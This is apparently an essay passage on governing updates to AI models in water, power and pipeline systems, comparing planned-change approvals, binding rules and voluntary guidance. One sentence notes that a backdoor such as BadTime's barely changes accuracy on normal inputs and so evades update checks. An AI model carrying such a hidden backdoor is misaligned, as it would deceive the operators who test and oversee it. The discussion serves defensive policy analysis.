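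A plan for the water company's demand model might allow monthly retraining on data from the same 40 stations, with the same inputs and scaling figures. Each version would need an average error of at most 5% at every station and at most 7% on days above 30°C. If the overall error at one station reached 6%, the vendor would need the company's consent to release that version there.

This would suit forecasting and fault-detection models well, because they have measurable errors and vendors retrain them for predictable reasons. It would suit a maintenance assistant less well, because the vendor can't plan a change that a language-model company hasn't announced, and a short list of pass marks can't cover every question a technician might ask.

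The bigger obstacle is that industrial AI has no equivalent of the FDA. The AI Act adopts the idea of planned changes, but the vendor of an infrastructure model usually approves its own plan. A central regulator would also struggle to judge the effect of a change, because plants can use the same model very differently. The operator knows what the output does in its own plant, so it may be better placed to approve the plan, through its contract. The plan would still offer little protection against tampering, because a backdoor like BadTime's barely changes a model's accuracy on normal inputs.

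### Binding rules or voluntary guidance?

FERC favours binding rules for the grid because it thinks today's supply-chain plans don't protect well enough against the threats. Binding rules also help small operators that can't negotiate contract clauses with their vendors, since vendors can't refuse to follow the law.

Critics answer that legislators regulate before anyone knows how to comply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that this year's amendment only postponed the problem. The delay gives that argument some support. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI by October 2026. Without the amendment, vendors would have had to meet legal requirements before the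 technical standards meant to explain them were available.

Voluntary guidance can leave large gaps in security, as US water utilities show. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged the order in court, and the agency withdrew it. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic requirements of an older law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some still used default passwords. The American Water Works Association, one of the challengers, now supports binding standards that the industry would write under EPA oversight, so part of the dispute is about who writes the rules.

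Those figures also show that a binding law doesn't guarantee compliance. Power companies break rules too, despite regular audits. In 2019, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards.

There is much less evidence that either approach prevents attacks. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the first version of CIP-013, which took effect only in October 2020, months after the infected SolarWinds updates began to spread. The attack therefore doesn't test the rule, but it does show a limit, because the infected updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature and would have passed a check of source and integrity.

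Pipeline security is the most useful example of how to write a rule. The US Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary guidelines until ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The agency issued binding orders within weeks, and operators complained that some of the detailed requirements didn't suit industrial equipment. A year later, it rewrote the orders to specify results and let companies choose the methods.

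The best candidate for a binding rule on model updates is a requirement that vendors tell operators about every change. It would need no new technical standard, cost vendors little and let each plant decide how much testing a change needs. Guidance is better suited to the testing, at least until regulators have evidence about which tests work.
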